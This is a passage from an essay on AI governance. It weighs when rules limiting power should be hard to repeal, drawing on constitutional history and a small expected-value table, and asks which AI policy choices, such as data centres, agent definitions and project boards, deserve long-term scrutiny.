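Slowing AI development would delay many such decisions at once. MacAskill thinks both American and Chinese leaders might want this if progress became fast enough to threaten their positions, but each would worry that the other was cheating. One of his solutions is for a single country or alliance to gain a large lead and then slow down. He acknowledges that this could give that country or alliance far too much power.

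### When a rule should be hard to repeal

Expiry dates and easy repeal are dangerous for rules that limit power. Suppose a law forbids military AIs from obeying orders to overthrow the government. If it expired after 20 years, a president who wanted to seize power would only have to block its renewal. If a simple majority could repeal it, the president might only need loyal legislators to win a majority in one election.

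Many constitutions make some rules very hard to change. Germany's, written in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Madison defended permanence in his reply to Jefferson, arguing that a government with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, that factions would fight over each renewal, and that property would lose value if the laws protecting it might lapse.

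The earlier example can show when a rule is worth making permanent. Suppose keeping the rule repealable lets the government limit the harm from a bad rule to 2 units, but also creates a 10 per cent chance that someone seeking power will remove a good rule and destroy all its value.

| Chance that the rule is good | Value if repealable | Value if permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.0 |

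With these numbers, making a rule permanent is better only if the rule has more than about an 89 per cent chance of being good. A ban on secretly making AIs loyal to one leader might meet that standard, but a compute threshold clearly doesn't.

People can also be very confident and wrong. The framers of the US Constitution used Article V to protect several arrangements from amendment. One was a rule that Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day it could. Another was each state's equal vote in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. That protection has no end date, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people.

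Legislators can reduce the conflict between flexibility and protection by treating powers and limits differently. Emergency powers could expire unless a large majority renewed them, a safeguard that Motsenok and colleagues suggest for measures that restrict rights. Limits on those powers could stay in force unless a large majority repealed them. This is harder when a law both grants power and limits it. A licensing system for AI limits what companies can do and gives officials power over them, so its supporters and opponents would classify it differently.

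### Which choices need a long view now

Thinking through a rule's effects over fifty years takes time that officials could spend on the next rule, so they should do it only for a few kinds of choice.

The first choices to examine are those that are hard to reverse. Collingridge's warning signs that a technology would be hard to change were long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Data centres and the power stations that supply them fit this description. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which officials build extra capacity in case demand grows, people use more because the supply is there, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. Governments could repeat this mistake with AI. Granting AIs legal rights would also be hard to reverse, because withdrawing those rights could be cruel if AIs turned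 out to have moral status, and politically difficult in any case.

Choices that others are likely to copy also deserve more care than their immediate effects would justify. For example, some US states wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into law even after President Trump had revoked the order that introduced it. Whoever writes the first legal definition of an AI agent should consider what would happen if twenty other legislatures adopted it word for word.

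The most important choices may be those that affect who makes the next decision. MacAskill argues that a project that built superintelligent AI could gradually become something like a world government. Its board would probably have the final say whenever the AI's instructions were unclear, so the rules for choosing that board could matter more than anything else the project wrote down. On a smaller scale, who is allowed to change a compute threshold matters more than its initial level.

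A deadline for reporting incidents needs much less of this attention, since legislators can change it easily and it gives nobody control over later rules. The three-year limit on state laws in the draft federal AI act needs more. It would be fairly easy to reverse, but it would decide who could write rules for AI development during years when that might matter most.
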